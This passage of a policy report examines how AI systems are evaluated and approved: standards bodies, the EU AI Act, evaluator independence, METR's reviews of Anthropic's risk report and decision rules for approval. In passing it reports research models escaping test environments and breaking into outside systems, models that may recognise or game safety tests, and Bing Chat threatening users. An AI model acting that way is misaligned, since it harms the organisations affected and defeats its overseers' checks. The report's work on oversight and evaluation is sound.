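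Esposito and Zhang also define validity by how well a test separates the best systems. This definition suits a ranking but not a minimum standard, because under it a brake test that every car passes would have no validity.

Expert judgement is most clearly the bottleneck for tests of specialist knowledge, such as the virology test. Once the leading models outscore most virologists, few people can write a harder question and be sure of the answer. A regulator that relies on such a test should budget for new questions with every generation of models.

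## Standards bodies and independent evaluators

A regulator that can't write new questions for every generation of models has to rely on other people's tests. It can refer to a rule published by a standards body or accept the findings of an outside evaluator. Trust in a standard comes from the way experts agreed on it, while trust in an evaluator comes from its freedom to report unfavorable results.

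### How a standards body writes a standard

At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national members first vote on whether the world needs a new standard. A committee of experts then writes a draft, circulates it for comment and answers objections. The draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The whole process usually takes about three years. ISO calls the result a consensus even if some members still disagree, as long as no important group continues to oppose a substantial point.

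Following a standard is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it, and the standard may leave some requirements undecided. ISO's standard on biometric spoofing, for example, supplied the test method, but NIST chose the pass mark.

Some bodies work faster. Abdu and Jacobs mention the Internet Engineering Task Force, which accepts "rough consensus", and the small groups of companies that began writing their own standards around the 1980s. The companies saved time by skipping wider consultation, so their standards reflected a narrower set of interests.

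A few researchers can create a benchmark without a committee by writing the questions, running some models and publishing a paper. The benchmark becomes important if enough developers report scores on it. OpenAI could create SWE-bench Verified and later abandon it without giving other developers a vote.

### The argument that AI tests borrow authority

In most industries, testers check products against an agreed standard. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the tests came first and now stand in for the missing standards. Somebody has decided whose safety each test covers and in which languages, usually without asking the people affected. Even so, a score looks neutral because it is a number, and the people who wrote the test look like experts on its subject, even when the subject is child safety or elections. The test also appears to suit every user because developers run it on every model.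 Since nobody has agreed which test fits which purpose, a company can choose the tests its product does well on.

Abdu and Jacobs cite, among other examples, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was much less developed than aircraft and car testing and needed more funding. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation and leaving decisions to technical experts, many of whom work for AI companies. His testimony may have had that effect, but he was right that the tests were immature.

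Abdu and Jacobs don't think making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, because standards bodies have politics too. Large companies have pushed for complicated standards that smaller competitors struggle to meet, and have funded the research that committees rely on. They recommend agreeing on goals before anyone designs a test, with the public represented in the process. Their essay is good evidence of how companies and officials talk about evaluations, but it doesn't measure how often an official has trusted a benchmark because it sounded like a standard.

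### The case against waiting for consensus

ISO usually needs three years to develop a standard, while SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, doubles about every 3.6 months. If that trend continued for three years, a committee that started with tasks at the limit of current models would publish its test when models could do tasks about 1,000 times as long.

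A standards committee could specify the testing procedure instead of the questions, with rules for keeping questions secret, how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities, and what they must report. Testers could then replace the questions every few months under the same rules.

Standards and independent evaluations only work if experts know how to measure the thing in question. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, sees a consensus emerging that today's evaluations fall short, but agreeing on a better test is much harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of such behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game the tests. Cotra therefore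 worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, and wants companies to make their evidence public so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

How long a regulator should wait for a standard depends on the subject. A standard for measuring false face matches is feasible now because everyone agrees on what a false match is, whereas a standard for measuring the risk of losing control of AI would consist mostly of current guesses.

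### The EU's standards for high-risk AI

The EU relies on formal standards for the AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that identifies people by their faces, marks exams or sorts job applications. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness but doesn't define that level. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions, along with the measure they used. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement.

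Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the detailed standards at the Commission's request. Experts from national standards bodies draft each standard, and those bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then assesses the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the authorities presume that a system that meets the standard satisfies the parts of the Act that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

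A company that sells software for sorting job applications has to decide for itself how accurate the software must be, and be ready to defend that decision, unless a standard sets the requirement. If a standard does, the company can show that it complied, and an authority that disagrees has to explain why that was not enough. Much of the decision about how to balance wrong approvals against wrong refusals then moves from officials to the committee that writes the standard.

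The standards are badly late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, over a year before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The first reference appeared only in October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026). By then the EU had given companies more time, without changing their duties. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a 16-month delay for standalone high-risk systems, with a further deadline in August 2028.

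The October standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, which means how a company organises its work. It doesn't specify how accurate an exam-marking system should be, so when it appeared, no provider could earn the presumption of conformity on accuracy by passing a test. It is still undecided whether the later standard on accuracy and robustness will name a test or a number. A single number for every high-risk system would make little sense, because wrongly failing a student and wrongly matching a face do different kinds of harm. But the standard could require providers to report error rates for each group at the setting that customers use. The Home Office left those rates out of its summary of the police face search.

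Standards also affect how much outside checking there is. The Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. For some biometric systems, it requires an outside body to do the assessment unless the provider has fully applied the relevant standards. A weak standard could therefore let a company avoid an independent check by meeting requirements that are easy to satisfy.

The EU's highest court has held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. It therefore matters who sits on the committees that write them and what those committees discuss. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that the Commission was asked in late November to make the process more open.

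### What makes an evaluator independent

The evaluator's independence depends on four things:

- who pays, and whether the payment depends on the result
- who chooses the tests
- what the evaluator can see, from a finished product to internal records
- whether the evaluator can publish without the company's permission

NIST's face recognition test does well on all four criteria. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the UK police algorithm does less well on publication, because the public learned the results over a year after police chiefs did. Companies that write their own crash studies, such as Waymo, have to earn trust by letting outsiders check the data.

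Access is the hardest part of evaluating language models independently. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but recent events support its argument.

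The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that contractors' conversations went unfiltered for eleven months after Anthropic introduced the filters. Testing the released model with its filters on could not have revealed this.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that research models escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but notes that outsiders had no way to discover or verify it.

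### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to July 15. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The misalignment section closely resembles a safety case. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this review is far from independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

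In October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This distinction matters to regulators because a reason based on limited capabilities will no longer hold as models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

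METR could not determine in its review how large the risk was. It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could find gaps in the argument but not errors in the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor points after seeing Anthropic's comments.

The terms for later work are better. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The table compares the October review with METR's November 5 work on the risk from AI that automates AI research. The November conclusion comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's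 Risk Report* (2026).

| | October 20, misalignment | November 5, automated research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto or redact | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
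| METR's conclusion | Risk probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities | Risk low, but an early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

METR had access to far more evidence in November than before, but could share less of the important evidence with readers. This was still better than saying nothing, because METR was able to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same documents.

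Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make outside evaluations useful now that leading companies have promised access. METR's reviews suggest that evaluators need to state how much each conclusion depends on material that readers can't check. A regulator with the power to see the redacted evidence could then examine it privately.

METR has been willing to criticise a company it depends on for access. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

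Outside review can also turn up facts by accident. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The incidents also show that evaluators need to be competent as well as independent. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, whose test environment was supposed to have no internet access but had been connected by a configuration mistake.

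### Checking the evaluators

The EU's AI Office wants to score evaluators of the most capable general-purpose models on expertise and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators need expertise in the risk they are assessing and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. In July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, who asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. It published its response in October and says its views may change.

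Evaluators have proposed their own rules in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter would exclude organisations that AI companies own, govern or do other significant business with. It would also ban payment that depends on the findings, give evaluators full editorial control, and have each company admit several organisations so that readers can see where the evaluators disagree.

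Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's longer guidelines because they don't cover recent employment or pending job offers, and because an evaluator's donors can still hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The hardest problem Bak-Coleman raises is that an evaluator who expects to need a company's permission for access again has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions it. Disclosure can't remove that incentive while the company decides who gets access.

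The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies would no longer choose their own auditors, so an auditor would have much less to gain from pleasing any particular company.

Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, provide good evidence that auditors report more accurately when they are independent of the companies they audit. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors, approved by the state regulator, to measure their emissions, but each plant chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues compared these audits with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while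 the true share was 59 percent. For a random half of the plants, the researchers chose the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to wrongly report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors and how much from rechecking their work. Rechecking is also much easier for chimney smoke, which a second team can measure again. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for the chance that a model will escape human control. The clearinghouse would therefore be most useful for tests with clear right answers, such as whether hidden instructions in an email can hijack an agent.

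Another weakness of the American proposal is that companies would opt in to the fee, so those with the most to hide could stay out. Driverless car companies with poor records similarly have less reason to publish their mileage. The proposal also calls for direct government oversight, but it warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. That influence could also reach the clearinghouse.

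### California's debate on mandatory audits

California has started by regulating auditors, with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other creates a state register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits the law covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Xinhua describes rules about who may audit and how the state recognises them, whereas the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) suggests that developers must now have audits.

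The laws define an audit as an assessment of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer ran every test in its published safety framework without judging whether the tests were good. That confirmation is still useful, and it avoids Cotra's problem because it doesn't require a settled way to measure the risk itself.

The Business Software Alliance opposed both laws, arguing that California would create its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. Complying with several sets of rules would be expensive for companies, but the EU's experience suggests that a state might wait a long time for the standards. OpenAI supported the laws and called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do.

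Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether evaluators should have to work inside the leading companies, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, says legislators are still learning about two problems, conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology. Whether to define an adequate audit is the more urgent question, because companies could otherwise easily meet an audit requirement by choosing a lenient audit.

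Companies' voluntary promises are an unreliable substitute for a legal duty. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The company signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the agreements fell short of the pledge. According to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, a California bill called the Assure Act would put outside auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to the development of models.

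## How much evidence each kind of decision needs

Even when an evaluator has full access to a system, the regulator still has to decide how sure it must be before approving it. That depends on how bad it would be to keep useful products from people with a strict pass mark, or to let dangerous ones through with a lenient one. Premise 6, that the pass mark reflects a defensible choice between wrong approvals and wrong refusals, holds only if somebody has weighed these two mistakes against each other.

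### A rule for approval

Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a system is unsafe, given everything the regulator knows. Let La be the loss from approving an unsafe system and Lr the loss from refusing a safe one. The expected losses are:

- from approving: p × La
- from refusing: (1 − p) × Lr

Approving is better when the first loss is smaller than the second, which is the same as:

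p < Lr / (La + Lr)

The highest acceptable probability that an approved system is unsafe depends only on how bad it is to approve an unsafe system relative to refusing a safe one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50 percent. If approving an unsafe system is 20 times as bad, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

In an invented example with this 20-to-1 ratio, a regulator believes that 20 percent of the systems companies submit are unsafe. Safe systems pass its test 95 percent of the time, and unsafe ones 40 percent. Out of 1,000 systems, 760 of the 800 safe ones and 80 of the 200 unsafe ones pass. A system that passes therefore has an 80 in 840 chance of being unsafe, or about 9.5 percent. That is twice the limit, so the regulator should not approve it yet.

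Suppose the 840 systems then take a second test that is as good as the first and independent of it, and 722 safe systems and 32 unsafe ones pass. The chance that a system that passed both tests is unsafe is 32 in 754, or about 4.2 percent, so the regulator can approve these systems.

The table compares this policy with others. Each wrong refusal counts as a loss of 1, and each wrong approval counts as a loss of 20.

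| Policy for 1,000 systems | Unsafe approved | Safe refused | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 200 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Approve after one pass | 80 | 40 | 1,640 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Approve after two independent passes | 32 | 78 | 718 |

Approving systems after one pass would do twice as much damage as refusing every system, even though the test is fairly good. Approving them after two passes would be only slightly better than refusing them all.

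Failing the first test is much stronger evidence than passing it. Of the 160 systems that fail, 120 are unsafe, so a fail raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 20 to 75 percent, while a pass lowers it only to 9.5 percent. This supports the practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed, who gave low scores more weight than high ones.

### When two tests share a flaw

The second test helps only if it catches unsafe systems that the first missed. Suppose the 80 unsafe systems passed because their developers had trained them on leaked questions, and the second test uses the same questions. All 80 pass again, along with 722 safe systems. A system that passes both tests then has an 80 in 802, or about 10 percent, chance of being unsafe. That chance is slightly higher than after one pass, because the second test removed only safe systems.

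Even a small overlap between the two tests can put the regulator over the limit. If the second test were independent of the first, it would pass 40 percent of the unsafe systems that the first one passed. To stay under the limit, it can pass no more than 45 percent of them.

A regulator therefore usually learns more from a different kind of evidence than from another test of the same kind. Two simulations of a driverless car may both leave out icy roads if engineers built them from the same driving data, but a winter trial on a test track would include them. One pass on a better first test would also be enough, if unsafe systems passed that test less than 19 percent of the time.

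### Choosing the numbers

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If only 10 percent of submitted systems were unsafe, a system that passed once would have about a 4.5 percent chance of being unsafe, and the regulator could approve it. A company and a regulator that start from different probabilities could therefore reach opposite decisions, even if they agree about the test and about how bad each mistake is. Publishing the numbers they used would at least show where they disagree.

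Setting the losses is harder because they fall on different people. Victims of crime may lose if police stop using a face search. If police use it at a low threshold, the people it wrongly matches lose, and in the National Physical Laboratory's test these were disproportionately Black and Asian. The formula adds up the losses regardless of who suffers them. A legislature can reasonably decide that their distribution matters and set a separate limit on the harm to any one group.

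Regulators can also change the losses by monitoring a new system closely. If they would stop an unsafe system after a tenth of the harm, La falls from 20 times Lr to 2 times, and the limit rises to 33 percent. In the example, they could then start a trial before the system had passed any tests. This works for harms that build up gradually and that monitoring can detect, such as minor car crashes, but not for a language model that might help someone start an epidemic, because the worst harm could come all at once.

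The rule requires very little evidence for a precaution that does little harm if it proves unnecessary. If missing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as adding an unnecessary filter, the filter is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.1 percent. Anthropic therefore had enough reason to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out the danger.

### What reviews of benchmark quality found

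To use the rule, a regulator has to know how often unsafe systems pass the test. Benchmark papers seldom give this figure, and many don't even show how much a score varies by chance.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), the full study behind the policy brief on 24 benchmarks, scored each of its 46 criteria as 0, 5, 10 or 15. A 15 means the benchmark fully meets the criterion, and the researchers considered an average of 10 reasonably good. The average scores were 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation, which includes working code and protection against leaked questions. The benchmarks averaged 5.62 on reporting statistical significance.

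A benchmark could get full marks from Reuel and colleagues and still measure the wrong thing, because they left construct validity to experts in each subject. They also gave every criterion equal weight, so stating the licence counts as much as reporting statistical significance. The scores help to identify a badly built test, but they can't show that a well-built one suits a particular decision.

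Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined construct validity in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 conference papers for new language model benchmarks, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers selected. The table shows how many of these followed some basic practices.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
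| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the benchmarks that gave a definition were defining a quality with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Many also used whatever questions were available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy because calculators aren't allowed. A good score therefore doesn't predict how a model will handle large numbers.

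These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample contains only conference papers, so it provides little evidence about official tests such as NIST's.

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks. They grouped the criticisms into nine challenges:

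1. Developers collect and document test data poorly.
2. Tests don't measure what their authors say they measure.
3. Tests ignore the social and cultural setting in which people will use a system.
4. Most tests cover only text, usually in English, and run only once.
5. Commercial competition rewards high scores more than self-criticism.
6. Developers can game the results.
7. Researchers adopt a benchmark because it is popular, not because it is good.
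8. Models improve so fast that tests become too easy.
9. Nobody can write a test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

One example is a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but was actually detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. A second hospital's X-rays could have contained the same clue, so passing a test there too would have added little evidence that the model could recognise collapsed lungs.

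Eriksson and colleagues began with one critical paper, followed its references and citations, and kept only works that mainly criticise benchmarks. Their review is therefore useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does. They conclude that benchmarks are "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of assuring policymakers that AI is safe. The rule for approval supports this conclusion when a test is weak, but a weak test can still be part of the evidence.

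*AI benchmarking* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, turns the findings into conditions for relying on a benchmark. These include clear documentation, defined tasks and scoring, protection against gaming, regular updates, and attention to errors as well as successes. An official could use the list to reject bad benchmarks, but not to decide what score is good enough.

### The comparison with drug approval

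People who want stricter rules for AI often compare it with medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration has traditionally expected two well-controlled trials before it approves a new drug. At the usual level of statistical significance, a useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of appearing beneficial in one trial. If the trials are independent, it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both. The second test in the invented example follows the same logic.

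Medicine also shows why a convincing indirect measure may not be enough. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. But in a randomised trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A benchmark score is an indirect measure too, and premise 4 can fail in the same way.

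The comparison with drug trials works best for AI with one narrow job. A hospital could randomly assign patients to doctors with and without a diagnostic tool and count the missed diagnoses. The comparison works less well for general-purpose language models. Regulators approve a drug for a stated condition and dose, whereas people use one chatbot for homework, legal advice and programming. A pill also has the same ingredients years after its trial, but a company may replace a model before a trial ends, as happened during the eight-week biology trial by Hong and colleagues. Attackers also try thousands of ways to make a language model dangerous, and drug trials have no equivalent.

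### The comparison with expert evidence in court

Courts, by contrast, must decide whether a jury should hear an expert at all. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether the expert's method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether other experts accept it. Most of these questions would also help an official reading a benchmark paper.

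A later case, *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), is even closer to the problem of giving results too much weight. An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts cited studies in which infant mice developed tumours after huge injected doses. The Supreme Court said that a judge can exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. A judge could, for the same reason, have excluded an opinion that presented IBM's 34.7 percent error rate for gender classification as a rate of mistaken identity.

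The standards of proof in court also fit the approval rule. Civil cases usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, which treats wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting it as equally bad. For criminal cases, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrong conviction is ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal, the court should convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1/11, or about 9 percent.

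A court can exclude weak evidence and then rule against whoever had to prove the case, but a regulator that ignores a weak study still has to decide what to do about the product. If companies don't need permission to sell it, ignoring the study leaves it on sale. Several weak results can also justify action together if they don't share a flaw. Regulators also have to judge systems that may change next month, while courts mostly judge past events.

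### Evidence before binding rules

People in AI policy disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is poor. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for policy informed by scientific understanding and argued that the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025).

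This caution is reasonable because a strict rule can block useful products, is hard to repeal, and may be aimed at the wrong danger. Bommasani's group also wants research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. A model that gives a novice alarming instructions adds little risk if the novice could find them online. That is why the biology trial included a group with only the internet.

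The group wants governments to do more than wait, and it supports evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring. People who share its view often also want legal protection for outside researchers who test products in good faith. Such protection would help because a company's terms of service may otherwise forbid the tests that would reveal a fault.

The main weakness is that "a high evidentiary standard" doesn't specify a number. If a government restricts a product only when it is 95 percent sure the product is dangerous, it treats a wrong restriction as 19 times as bad as a wrong permission. That ratio might be right for a ban on a useful medical tool, but it is very hard to defend for a filter on a model that could contribute to an epidemic.

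### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding evidence before acting favours inaction, because the available evidence is biased. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and past experience is weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, a record statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

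Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Lack of evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner.

Their 15 proposals include registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while the UK and the US had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since required incident reports from the largest developers.

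A law requiring every developer to document risks would also stop companies from protecting themselves by staying silent. Lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a danger can help an opponent in court, so without such a law, a careful company has a reason not to record the danger.

Some process rules have a bigger downside than the "practically negligible" one that Casper and colleagues see in registration. California's disengagement reports gave officials little information about the safety of driverless cars and rewarded risky test driving. Process rules should be judged separately, by whether the information they produce could help an official make a better decision.

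Both groups want more evaluation and disclosure. They mainly disagree about which mistake governments should risk while waiting for better evidence. Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 proposals were vague and that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation could affect. The 2024 group has since published such ties, which are a reason to check its argument carefully but don't refute it.

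### Whether benchmarks can certify deep learning at all

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that regulators can't use benchmarks to establish the safety of deep learning systems. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of a crash, so a car that protects its passengers at 100 kilometres per hour should also protect them at 60. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so safe answers to one set of questions don't guarantee safe answers to similar ones.

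They tested this on 11 modestly sized models, using 160 dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse. They presented each request with 20 formats and instructions, changing details such as capital letters but not the request itself. Another language model judged the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the wording, and for one by as much as 20. Typically, about 24 percent of pairs of wordings differed significantly, while chance alone would produce about 5 percent.

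The experiment is good evidence against approving a model based on one score from one wording. It is weaker evidence against benchmarks in general, since the experiment is a benchmark and it measured the problem well. A regulator could require tests with 20 wordings and judge the model by its worst result. This wouldn't guarantee how the model performs on other wordings, but regulators approve drugs without a guarantee, and often without a full theory of how the drugs work.

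Stanovsky and colleagues would replace benchmark requirements with two tiers. High-risk uses, such as diagnosis, legal decisions and autonomous vehicles, would need a human in the loop and audits of real results. For lower-risk uses, such as summarising text, companies would have to give users clear warnings.

A general requirement for human involvement would be a mistake because, given Waymo's record, putting a person back in control of its cars could cause more injuries. Human checks can also fail, as British inspectors found with police face searches. The proposal to audit real results is much better supported. Waymo's results are convincing because they come from traffic rather than a test set. This fits the narrower claim that a benchmark alone can't certify a system before people use it.

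### Evaluation in use under existing law

In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US federal agencies already have the legal powers to test AI properly. A 1993 law requires them to set goals and report results. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires evaluation plans for significant programmes. Purchasing rules let agencies demand prototypes, inspect what they buy and monitor its quality afterwards.

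One proposal has three levels of evaluation. Agencies would report basic performance measures for every AI project. For higher-stakes projects, contracts would require ongoing quality checks. For the most important systems, agencies would run pilots or randomised trials, which can show what difference the system makes.

A trial with Colorado's labour department shows why a comparison group matters. It tested an AI assistant that helps staff gather facts about unemployment claims. Staff liked the assistant, and results were better than in the past, so a pilot without a comparison group might have led the department to buy it to save time. But the trial did not find the time savings the researchers had expected. It did suggest that different reviewers might make more consistent decisions with the tool, which could be worth paying for.

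Agencies have made little use of these powers. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI uses that affected people's rights, including facial recognition, but its 2025 evaluation plan did not mention AI. The department's system for selecting travellers and cargo for inspection beat every performance target in one report, but none of those targets covered accuracy or false positives. The Treasury has over 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators.

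Ho and colleagues acknowledge that performance laws can turn into paperwork, but say agencies can prevent this with specific outcomes, independent access to data, and real consequences when a vendor refuses testing. They answer the objection that evaluation slows innovation by arguing that it makes vendors compete on results instead of marketing. They also want Congress to bar enforcement of contract terms that forbid testing of AI systems that affect rights or safety. A US law school nearly signed a licence with such a term, but negotiated its removal.

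Evaluation in use is the best remedy for a test that doesn't predict real results, but it exposes people to the system before anyone knows how well it works. It also can't rule out a rare catastrophe, just as a few million miles can't establish a car's fatality rate. These US laws mainly govern what federal agencies do and buy, so they would not give a regulator the same powers over a chatbot that a company sells to the public.

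### Matching the evidence to the decision

A decision needs less evidence when a mistake would do little damage and officials can easily reverse the decision. An unnecessary investigation wastes some staff time. A short suspension delays the benefits of a safe system, but it can give investigators time to find out whether a fault is serious. An approval can need more evidence than a purchase because it may expose millions of people to a system, while a purchase commits one buyer to one use.

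The evidence needed for a ban depends on the reason for it, so the table lists bans based on errors separately from bans based on rights or security.

| Decision | Least evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A credible sign of a fault or a dangerous ability, even from a related task | Gender Shades gave officials good reason to test face recognition |
| Suspend | Evidence of a serious fault in the version in use, or that the company withheld safety information | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the dragging crash |
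| Buy | A test of the exact version and settings on the buyer's own task, including how many errors staff catch | A hospital checks draft discharge letters against its own records |
| Approve | Different kinds of evidence, without a shared flaw, that put the chance of serious harm below a stated limit, plus monitoring in use | A driverless car company supports its safety case with simulation, track and road tests, then reports crashes and mileage |
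| Ban because of errors | Evidence that serious harm would continue with the best available product and realistic safeguards | The error rate quoted in Oakland did not meet this standard, because it came from a different task |
| Ban because of rights or security | Evidence for that specific threat, which need not include a test score | San Francisco based its ban mainly on the danger of government surveillance |
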